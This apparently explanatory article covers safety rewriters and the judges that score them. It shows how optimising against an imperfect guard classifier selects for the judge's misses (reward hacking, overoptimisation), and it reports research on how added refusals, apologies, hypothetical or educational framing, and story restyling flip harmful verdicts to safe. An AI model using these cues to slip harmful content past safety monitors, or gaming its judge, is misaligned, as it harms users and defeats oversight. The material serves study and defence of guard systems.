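# When a safety rewriter learns to satisfy its judge instead of being safe

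## How a rewriter and a safety judge work together

Companies that run AI models often add a safety judge, a second model that scores text or images for harm. The judge may be a guard classifier, trained specifically to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, or an LLM judge, a general large language model (LLM) that grades an output against a written rubric. The simplest systems use the judge as a filter, releasing what it marks safe and blocking the rest. Some systems add a rewriter, a learned component that changes a prompt, an instruction or an output to raise its safety score. The user then receives altered text instead of the refusal a filter would have sent.

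The judge's score measures harm imperfectly. If developers train or select a rewriter on that score, the rewriter may score higher without making the text less harmful, or by making it harmless but useless.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I shut it up for good?" "For good" could mean hurting the dog, so an input rewriter changes the prompt to "How can I get a neighbour's dog to bark less at night?" before the model sees it. The model drafts an answer that suggests talking to the neighbour, keeping a log of the noise, and slipping the dog a sleeping tablet. The safety judge estimates a 0.81 probability that this draft is harmful. That is above the system's limit of 0.5, so an output rewriter removes the tablet and suggests a visit to the vet. The judge scores the new version at 0.06, and the system releases it. If the score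 had stayed above 0.5, the system would have tried again for up to a fixed number of rounds before sending a refusal.

*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) implements the output half of this loop. When its judge marks a response unsafe, it also identifies the written policies that the response most probably breaks. The rewriter receives the user's question, the response and those policies, and the same judge scores the revision. The rewriter also learned from the judge's scores. It produced several candidate revisions for each training case and was trained to imitate the one the judge scored safest. A further round of training used pairs of candidates, one scored safe and the other unsafe. No outside grader took part, so the judge's scores determined both what the rewriter learned and what the user would receive.

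Other designs divide the work differently. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, use a router that detects the type of harm in a response and sends the response to a matching corrector. Harmless responses pass unchanged. The rewriter in *ReFrame* (2026) works on the user's input. It keeps the original wording if the model can answer it safely and otherwise writes a new, standalone instruction. The rewriter in *SHARD* (2026) is instructed to assume benign intent and preserve the user's underlying need for information.

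Rewriters are also in commercial use. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced that the games platform would rephrase profanity in chat instead of replacing it with hash marks, so "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!" Roblox concedes that the rephrasing will not always be perfect. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes an input rewriter from 2023. ChatGPT rewrote image requests, partly to get better pictures and partly to make the requests comply with OpenAI's guidelines, for instance by removing the names of public figures. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* gives customers of Amazon's cloud-computing business a recipe for an output loop, typically limited to two to five rounds. The loop checks whether a response agrees with a policy, such as one on parental leave, and not whether the response does harm.

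The safeguards described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* refuse and block rather than rewrite. OpenAI tested them with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For one of its two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden image that the safeguards would have let through. A filter like this doesn't change the items it checks, so its errors depend on what the model produces, whereas a rewriter produces new items to suit the judge.

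### Where optimisation can act

Four parts of the pipeline can be adjusted to raise the score. A system can try several wordings of the user's prompt and keep the one that scores best, or do the same with the finished output. A developer can search over the standing instructions, the text placed before every conversation to guide the model's behaviour, and keep the version that produces the best-scoring batch of answers. Training can adjust the weights, the numbers inside the rewriter or the model that determine what it writes. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, trained the answering model's weights using a reward that included the probability from Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier made by Meta.

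A bad rewrite of one prompt or output spoils one reply, but a bad instruction or a bad change to the weights affects every later conversation. A single system may also act at more than one of these places. For example, Bei and colleagues trained their rewriter's weights and then let it retry individual outputs.

### From text to a verdict

Many guard classifiers are language models that answer with a single word. *TWGuard* (2026) describes how to get a number out of such a model. The first token (the first word or piece of a word) that Llama Guard produces is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability that the model assigns to that token serves as the score. Inside the model, each possible token has a raw value. If z(unsafe) and z(safe) are the two values, and the model gives negligible weight to all other tokens, then

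p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z(unsafe) − z(safe))).

A difference of 1.45 between the two values gives a probability of 0.81, the score of the first draft about the dog. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard that instead measures how well the text fits each of the labels "unsafe" and "safe", and converts the difference into a probability by the same formula.

The judge then marks the text harmful if p is at least a threshold τ. Lek and colleagues use 0.5 in their comparisons because an operator often doesn't know what share of real traffic is harmful and so can't tune the threshold to it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. For some judges, changing the threshold has little effect. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict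 and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. LLM judges often return a grade instead of a probability, and the evaluator sets the pass mark.

### Counting the judge's errors

Here "positive" means harmful, as it does in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful item that the judge marks safe. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless item that the judge marks harmful. Attack studies look for misses because attackers need them, while studies of excessive caution look for false alarms. Papers that treat "safe" as the positive class swap the two names, so their "false positives" are harmful items marked safe.

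The table below shows invented scores that a judge gave to 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful. The example uses only four different scores to keep the arithmetic short.

| Judge's score for harm | Harmful responses | Harmless responses | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 790 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 65 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 15 | 80% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the judge flags every response that scored 0.7 or 0.9. It catches 80 of the 100 harmful responses, so its miss rate is 20%, and it wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends heavily on how common harmful responses are. If only 10 responses in 1,000 were harmful and the two error rates stayed the same, the judge would flag 8 harmful responses and about 50 harmless ones,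 and precision would drop to 14%.

Calibration is how closely a judge's scores match actual frequencies. A well-calibrated judge would be right about 90% of the responses it scored 0.9, but this one is right about only 80% of them. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the score and the actual share in each row, weighted by the number of responses. For this table it is about 0.105. Lek and colleagues measured the same quantity for 13 guards and found averages from 0.09 to 0.26.

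For a rewriter, the ten harmful responses in the top row matter most. They are confident misses, because the judge in effect gives them a 90% probability of being safe. Roblox sends a chat message to a larger model when its specialised models are uncertain about it. A second check like this helps with responses near the threshold, but a confident miss never triggers it.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a judge ranks items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The harmful item scores higher in 83,125 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.92. Changing the judge's four scores to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would preserve the order of the responses, and therefore the AUC, but raise the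 expected calibration error from 0.105 to 0.54. A judge can therefore rank well while its confidence scores are misleading. A judge with a good AUC can also perform poorly at a particular threshold. When Na limited the reasoning guard to false alarms on 1% of harmless items, its recall (the share of harmful items that a judge catches) fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

### What the rewriter maximises and what people want

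Let x be the original text and x′ the rewrite. The judge's safety score S(x′) is one minus its probability of harm. A typical rewriter looks for the x′ that maximises

S(x′) + λ · sim(x, x′),

where sim is some automatic measure of similarity and the weight λ sets how much similarity counts. Many systems leave the second term out. People want something else: low actual harm, H(x′), and preserved meaning, M(x, x′). Neither H nor M appears in the formula. S stands in for the first and sim, if present, for the second. When x is a prompt, the harm lies in the answer that it leads to, which puts one more step between the score and its target.

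Even an accurate S would not capture everything people want from the system. Ball and Haupt show this for a model whose replies pass through a filter, which blocks a reply when its probability of harm, t, is above a threshold. Let u be the reply's value to the user and c the loss from blocking a harmless reply. A released reply is worth u − t on average, and a blocked one is worth −c(1 − t). With u held constant, the value of a released reply falls as t rises towards the threshold. The value of a blocked reply rises as t moves beyond the threshold, because the filter is less likely to be blocking something harmless. Replies near the threshold therefore have the lowest value, and a model that has learned only to lower t may well end up producing them. This derivation assumes that the judge's score is the true probability of harm, but a rewriter's own search can make the score inaccurate.

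Whether a rewrite preserves meaning should be measured separately from whether it is safe. In Bei and colleagues' system, the judge accepted 99.1% of flagged responses after one rewrite. In a separate test, two outside LLM judges passed 77% of rewrites on safety, retained information and helpfulness together. Nearly all the failures were in retained information or helpfulness.

A meaning check automatically tests whether a rewrite has the same content as the original. It usually relies on entailment, where text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is. *BALAR* (2026) asks an LLM judge whether each text entails the other. A strict check requires entailment both ways, but the looser version in *BALAR* accepts entailment one way if neither text contradicts the other, so a rewrite can lose minor details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter rule,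 keeping a paraphrase only if an LLM judge finds that the facts match, with nothing added, removed or altered, and a separate entailment model finds that each text entails the other.

Checks that require entailment in both directions reject many good rewrites. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired short and long correct answers to 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that names Darwin and adds a date. The entailment probability averaged 0.291 over both directions, because the short answer does not entail the extra detail in the long one. A safety rewriter has the same problem because it is meant to remove content. Once the tablet is gone, the answer about the dog cannot entail the original. A check that requires only the original to entail the rewrite would accept that deletion, but it would also accept "There are several things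 you can try". The check therefore has to separate harmful content from the rest. Bei and colleagues' grading rubric tries to do this by penalising only the loss of legitimate content, so measuring meaning also depends on a model's judgement.

### Three ways to raise the score and fail

A rewriter fits the judge's quirks when it changes features of the text that affect the score but not the harm. Imagine a judge that gives "How do I kill a frozen program?" a safety score of 0.40. The rewriter puts "A quick question for a friendly expert:" in front and the score rises to 0.85, although the question was already harmless and its meaning hasn't changed. Real judges have such quirks too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guard models' scores vary across paraphrases with the same content, and vary more in smaller models.

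Passing harm, also called laundering, means that harmful content reaches the user in a form the judge misses. For example, a film forum might forbid spoilers, and the rewriter might turn "The butler did it" into "Keep an eye on whoever pours the tea". The judge finds no spoiler, but readers still learn the ending. AWS warns customers of a similar gap in its policy checker, which validates only what the policy's variables capture. The statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. Fitting a quirk in a harmful text is one way to pass harm, so both names can apply to the same rewrite.

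The opposite error is losing meaning, where the rewrite is safe because little of the original is left. Suppose a dog owner asks "Which mushrooms in my garden are poisonous?" and the rewriter, reacting to the word "poisonous", sends the model "What are some interesting facts about mushrooms?" The judge's score goes up, but the owner gets no answer. Lek and colleagues report a real case from their system, which masks the words that contribute most to a prompt's unsafe score and fills the gaps with safer ones, repeating until a second guard model accepts the prompt or the system reaches a limit on edits. It changed "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" into "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe".

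## Why maximising an imperfect score selects for its errors

A search can find a judge's errors without any information about how the judge works. It only has to produce several rewrites and favour those that score well. A harmful rewrite that the judge misses is then as likely to be selected as a safe one, and sometimes more likely. How much harm reaches users depends on the type of search and on how highly the judge ranks the harmful rewrites it misses.

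### Retrying until a rewrite passes

In an invented example, each candidate rewrite of a prompt is safe with probability 0.20, harmful and caught by the judge with probability 0.78, and harmful and missed with probability 0.02. The candidates are independent, and the judge raises no false alarms. The judge is fairly good, missing only one harmful rewrite in 40.

The simplest system makes up to N attempts, releases the first rewrite that passes, and refuses if none does. An attempt passes with probability 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22, so at least one of N attempts passes with probability 1 − 0.78^N. Of the rewrites that pass, a share of 0.02/0.22 is harmful. Therefore

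P(harm delivered) = (0.02 / 0.22) × (1 − 0.78^N).

This gives 2% for one attempt, 8.3% for ten, and never more than 9.1% (0.02/0.22) for any number of attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for the chance of delivering a correct answer. That chance levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Harm rises in this example only because refusals become rarer. The system refuses 78% of the time with one attempt and 8.3% of the time with ten. One in eleven of the rewrites that users receive is harmful, however many attempts the system makes. Retrying therefore exposes users to the judge's errors more often, without favouring those errors over safe rewrites.

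That changes if some prompts are harder than others. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with probabilities of 0.40 (safe), 0.58 (caught) and 0.02 (missed). For the other half, the rewriter never finds a safe version, so the probabilities are 0, 0.98 and 0.02. The averages are the same as before, but delivered harm is 11.5% at ten attempts and 46% at a hundred. This is because the easy prompts leave the loop early with a safe rewrite, while the hard ones stay in it until the judge makes a mistake.

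*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern for computer code, where unit tests take the place of the judge. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder ones that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Difficulty can vary widely. In Iyengar's example, a model attempts 128 maths problems and succeeds on an average of 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

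### Keeping the highest-scoring rewrite

Many systems use best-of-n instead: they draw n candidates and keep the one with the highest score. The order of the scores now matters. Return to the first example, with the same probabilities for every prompt, and suppose that misses score above all safe rewrites. The system then delivers harm whenever the n candidates include at least one miss:

P(harm delivered) = 1 − 0.98^n.

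That is 18.3% at n = 10 and 86.7% at n = 100. If safe rewrites score above all misses, the system delivers harm only when it has drawn no safe rewrite and at least one miss:

P(harm delivered) = 0.80^n − 0.78^n.

This rises to 3.9% at n = 4, falls to 2.4% at n = 10, and then vanishes.

Most real judges would fall between these extremes. Suppose the judge gives its top score to half of the misses and a tenth of the safe rewrites, and a lower passing score to the rest. A third of the top-scoring rewrites are then harmful, and delivered harm approaches one third as n grows.

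| System | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, safe rewrites score highest | 2% | 2.4% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Retry until one passes | 2% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Best-of-n, mixed top scores | 2% | 12.2% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Best-of-n, misses score highest | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | 100% |

The judge has the same error rate in every row, but the rows differ in where its errors sit in the ranking and whether the system uses the ranking. Iyengar proves the general rule that, as n grows, the quality of best-of-n's output approaches the quality of the candidates in the highest score band. Only 10 of the 800 responses rated safest by the previous section's four-level judge were harmful, so a longer search with that judge would bring delivered harm down towards 1%. Overall accuracy can't show the error rate in the top band, because a band that holds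 few ordinary texts hardly affects it.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested a closely related set-up, in which one model filters responses and another ranks them. They sampled 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts and removed those that the guard classifier Llama Guard 3 rejected. They then used a reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, to select the highest-scoring remaining response, and a separate classifier to determine whether that response was harmful.

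With the reward model Beaver, the share of harmful selections rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. Both runs used the same candidates, filter and harm labels, and in both, 1.6% of cases had no safe response that passed the filter. The difference came from cases in which a harmful response outscored every safe one, which made up 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

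Wachi and colleagues also prove that a very accurate filter can still fail this way. If misses outnumber safe responses at the very top of the ranking, by a margin that keeps growing as scores rise, the chance of selecting a miss approaches 100%. This can happen however rare misses are overall. If they make up a share ε of all outputs, searching a few times 1/ε candidates is enough for the failure to appear.

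### How far best-of-n moves the output

Researchers often describe the strength of a search by how far it moves a system from its starting behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability of output y before optimisation and π(y) the probability afterwards, then

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

with natural logarithms and a sum over all possible outputs. The value is zero if nothing has changed, and it is large if the system now often returns texts that used to be rare.

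For best-of-n, let u be an output's position in the judge's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a single draw, every u is equally likely. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so the best draw's position has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best draw's position gives log n − (n−1)/n.

Earlier papers used this expression as the exact KL divergence. It assumes that the system never draws the same output twice, however, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper limit:

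KL ≤ log n − (n−1)/n.

With just two equally likely outputs, for instance, the true value never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the expression grows without end.

The limit is 1.4 at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, so even a long search stays fairly close to the starting distribution. But this closeness is weak evidence of safety. In the worked example, delivered harm at n = 100 is 86.7% when misses score highest and almost zero when safe rewrites do, although the limit is the same in both cases.

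### Overoptimisation curves

Even in the worst row of the table, the system improves at first. When misses score highest, the chance that the user receives a safe rewrite is 0.98^n − 0.78^n. It rises from 20% at n = 1 to 73.6% at n = 11, because a longer search is less likely to end in a refusal, and then falls to 13.3% at n = 100. The judge's score rises throughout. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means continuing to raise a proxy score (a measurable stand-in for what people want) after the real objective has stopped improving.

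Much later work builds on the measurements that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality and called it the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models to score highly on the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

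The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and with the starting score set to zero, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d).

Here α reflects the early gain and β the damage from further optimisation. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because KL grows with the logarithm of n, a curve that peaked at 100 candidates would return to its starting level at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

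Ordinary random error doesn't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for favourable noise, and the share of the gain that is real is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). If the variances are equal, half the apparent improvement is real. This noise exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises with the score.

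Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data allows optimisation to go. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

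√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with. More data helps slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by about 41%. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

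These experiments all measured general response quality, using a second model or an LLM judge in place of people. None of them used a safety judge, so the values of α and β don't carry over to safety rewriters.

### Other shapes the curve can take

A rise followed by a fall is only one possibility. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied systems that draw several outputs and select among them by score. They describe four ways in which true quality can change as the search gets longer:

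- It improves throughout, because quality rises all the way up the proxy's ranking.
- It improves and then declines, because quality rises over most of the ranking but falls near the top. The worked example with misses at the top has this shape.
- It declines and then improves, because the middle of the ranking is worse than the bottom but the top is good.
- It declines from the start, because outputs with higher scores are worse.

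Their theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality is too broad. Suppose only two groups of rewrites are good: those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the judge's ranking and those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then delivers a good rewrite 10.1% of the time at n = 1, 11.2% at n = 2, 1.5% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The result does hold if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. A developer who sees quality fall and then recover can't assume the recovery will last.

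Khalaf and colleagues also ran experiments with small reward models trained on the labels of a larger one, drawing up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Definitions differ on when a decline counts as reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues use the term as soon as true quality drops from its peak. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses it only when quality falls below that of the system before optimisation. In the worked example with misses on top, the first definition applies after 11 candidates and the second only from 80, when the chance of a safe rewrite drops below the original 20%.

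### Weights, selection and prompts

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and selects among its outputs. A developer can also train the model's weights or revise its standing instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods. All three can exploit the same error in a judge. If the judge overrates long answers, training can make the model wordier, selection can keep the wordiest candidates, and revision can add an instruction to elaborate.

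Selection, training and prompt revision differ in which behaviours they can produce and how easily developers can inspect the change. Selection can return only what the model already produces, so finding a rare error takes many samples. Training can make a rare behaviour common, and developers can't easily see the change in the weights. Anyone can read a revised prompt, but its effects are hard to predict, since one added line may change the model's behaviour more than a long paragraph does. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate by copying the judge's vocabulary.

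How far each of the three can move the model from where it started only loosely limits the damage, so it is a poor basis for ranking them. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width M, optimisation can change the average error by at most M·√(KL/2). With ten candidates, the KL divergence is at most 1.4, but even that allows the average error to change by 84% of the range.

Wahi uses a counterexample to show that moving a system further from its original output distribution doesn't necessarily make it more vulnerable to its judge's errors. The system has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the judge wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One method can shift the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280. Another can shift them only to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a KL divergence of 0.013. The second method moves the system much less, but it raises the probability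 of the wrongly scored output, which the first method lowers.

A second illustration uses five outputs and two judges.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

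Judge A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while Judge B overrates the most common one, a. Average quality starts at 0.31. Wahi calculated the effects of best-of-n and of two simple mathematical models of the other methods. One model can shift probability freely, like training, and the other can shift it only in a fixed direction and by a limited amount, like a short prompt.

Under judge A, best-of-n raises quality to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as it settles on output e. The stand-in for training peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40. The stand-in for prompting ends at 0.60 because it can't move far enough to concentrate on e. This limit doesn't help under judge B, where the error is in an output that was common from the start, and the stand-in for prompting lowers quality to 0.04.

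If one method can produce everything that another can, its worst case is at least as bad as the other's. But a search may never find its worst case, so this doesn't predict which method will do more harm in practice. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, which is another reason not to compare methods by distance.

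### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers who train a model against a reward model often reduce the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting version. This KL penalty should keep the model near its starting behaviour, where the reward model is more reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

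Suppose a reply from the original model has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. A model can raise its average score by at least 10 by giving 1% of its replies scores above 1,000, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the original. It can get the same gain by giving 0.001% of its replies scores above a million, which requires only about 0.0003. The divergence shrinks as the high-scoring replies become rarer and more extreme. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, each change would require a divergence of about 10. With a heavy tail like 1/t³, a model can get an enormous reward while almost all of its replies stay the same. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality hardly changes either.

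When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. The two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for extreme scores with a method normally used to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training. Using the best text it found in 1% of replies would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 but raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

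Even light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selecting harder will find better texts, because real errors probably depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains the declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. If a judge is accurate on very good and very bad texts but noisy on mediocre ones, its highest scores will go to mediocre texts that it happens to overrate, and selecting harder won't find the best ones.

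A guard classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can't have a heavy tail. The raw difference between the values for "unsafe" and "safe" is unbounded, so a developer who optimises it loses this protection. A bounded score rules out only the extreme case, since the worked example delivers harm 86.7% of the time without any large scores. For rewards that do have heavy tails, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that is more sensitive to rare extremes.

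### When an imperfect score does no damage

If a judge's score is always the true score plus a constant, the ranking is still right, so best-of-n picks the same candidates as it would with a perfect judge. Wahi uses this case to show that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to lead to a decline. But a constant error can still matter when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold. If a judge's estimates of the probability of harm are all 0.2 too low, a limit of 0.5 lets through rewrites whose real probability is as high as 0.7.

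*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) examines when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. If the optimiser can choose any behaviour, including any random mixture of behaviours, the proxy must rank all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. If the optimiser can choose only from a finite list, less perfect proxies can also meet this condition. A system that compares three approved prompts is therefore easier to protect than one that trains its weights freely.

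A judge that falls short of this standard may still be useful over the range in which a system operates. In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, Llama Guard let harmful responses through, but using Skywork to choose among the responses it passed still reduced harm over 256 candidates. They caution that this result guarantees nothing for longer searches. Their proofs also assume that the system draws all its candidates independently. A rewriter that uses the judge's last verdict to write its next attempt breaks that assumption. They expect such a loop may amplify the filter's errors more strongly, but they did not test one.

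## What safety judges respond to besides harm

A rewriter can exploit a judge's quirks only if something other than harm affects the score. Researchers test for this by changing a text in a way that shouldn't affect its score and running the judge again. Some add a sentence before or after the original text, which keeps the harmful content intact, but the new sentence may make a claim of its own. Others rewrite the whole text, which is closer to what a safety rewriter does, but they then have to show that the meaning hasn't changed.

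A judge's verdict can also change when the input stays the same. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran 11 LLM judges repeatedly on the same material, with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and up to 5.7% of a judge's votes changed. A careful test therefore measures how often a judge's verdict changes on identical input, called the noise floor, and counts only shifts above that rate.

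### Wording that sounds like a refusal

Models often apologise when they refuse a request, so apologies are common in safe replies. To see whether judges rely on them, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant collected 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about five kinds of harm, including misinformation and self-harm. In one test, the judge compared a reply with the same reply plus an opening apology, so the correct answer was always a tie. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the version with the apology, with net win rates (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons) from 39% to 97%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest rate. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R, from the same company, preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

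In a second test, closer to ordinary use, the judge compared replies from two different models before and after an apology was added to every reply from one of them. The apology raised that model's win rate by at most 15 points, because real differences between the replies also affected the judge's choice. A rewriter that picks among several nearly identical drafts is probably closer to the first test, where a small cue can decide the result.

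Larger judges agreed with human raters more often than smaller ones, but they were not consistently less affected by such cues. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined three judges, some with opposing biases, and took the majority vote. This jury did better than most single judges, but apologies still swayed it.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a similar experiment on newer judges that label one reply at a time, as a safety pipeline would. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection of jailbreak attempts and added fixed sentences, leaving the original text unchanged. Adding a short refusal before a harmful reply, with a phrase presenting the rest as hypothetical, flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts to "safe", against a noise floor of 0.5%. It flipped 8.3% of the correct verdicts from Llama Guard 4, but under 1% of those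 from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen-Plus and OpenAI's guard gpt-oss-safeguard. DeepSeek-Chat's rate of 3.5% was below its own noise floor of 4.8%.

A false claim that the material was for a university course flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. Running the guard again would not have helped much, since 11.9% flipped in all three repeats. The short refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of its 17 verdicts on malware and hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because an added sentence blends into prose more easily than into code.

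Training data may explain why refusals have this effect. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the training data for WildGuard, a widely used guard classifier, and found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". A guard can fit such data well by treating refusal wording as proof of safety, even though a response can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions.

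Feng and colleagues then inserted refusals into harmful responses and counted a failure if any of three versions changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Refusals at the start changed WildGuard's verdict on 37.7% of all the harmful responses it was given, more than half of those it had originally caught. Three control sentences without a refusal changed it on only 0.7%. More complete refusals had more effect. A fragment changed the verdict in 4.6% of cases, a full sentence in 21.4%, and the sentence with an apology in 37.7%. Refusals in the middle or at the end also changed verdicts.

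Two guards were trained on data with more varied safe replies, including some that explained a danger or steered the user elsewhere. They failed in only about 5% of cases, close to their control rates. This is consistent with the weakness coming from training data but doesn't prove it, because the guards differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is undisclosed, also had the weakness, and their smaller versions were usually worse.

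Five of the guards also report whether a response refuses or complies. In a third to four fifths of the cases where the harm verdict flipped, the refusal label stayed the same, so the guards were not simply mistaking the whole response for a refusal. Feng and colleagues also found the components most responsible for the errors in seven guards and switched them off. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on one test set, while performance on ordinary responses barely changed. Guards with a refusal label could still recognise genuine refusals afterwards, so recognising a refusal does not depend on treating it as evidence of safety.

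### Style, length and position

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) measured how presentation affects the miss rates of four judges, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses with human labels. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report and a story, with instructions to keep the information. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time. A separate test left the responses intact and added long passages that declined the request and discussed the importance of safety.

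| Judge | Original | As a story | Passage after | Passages before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
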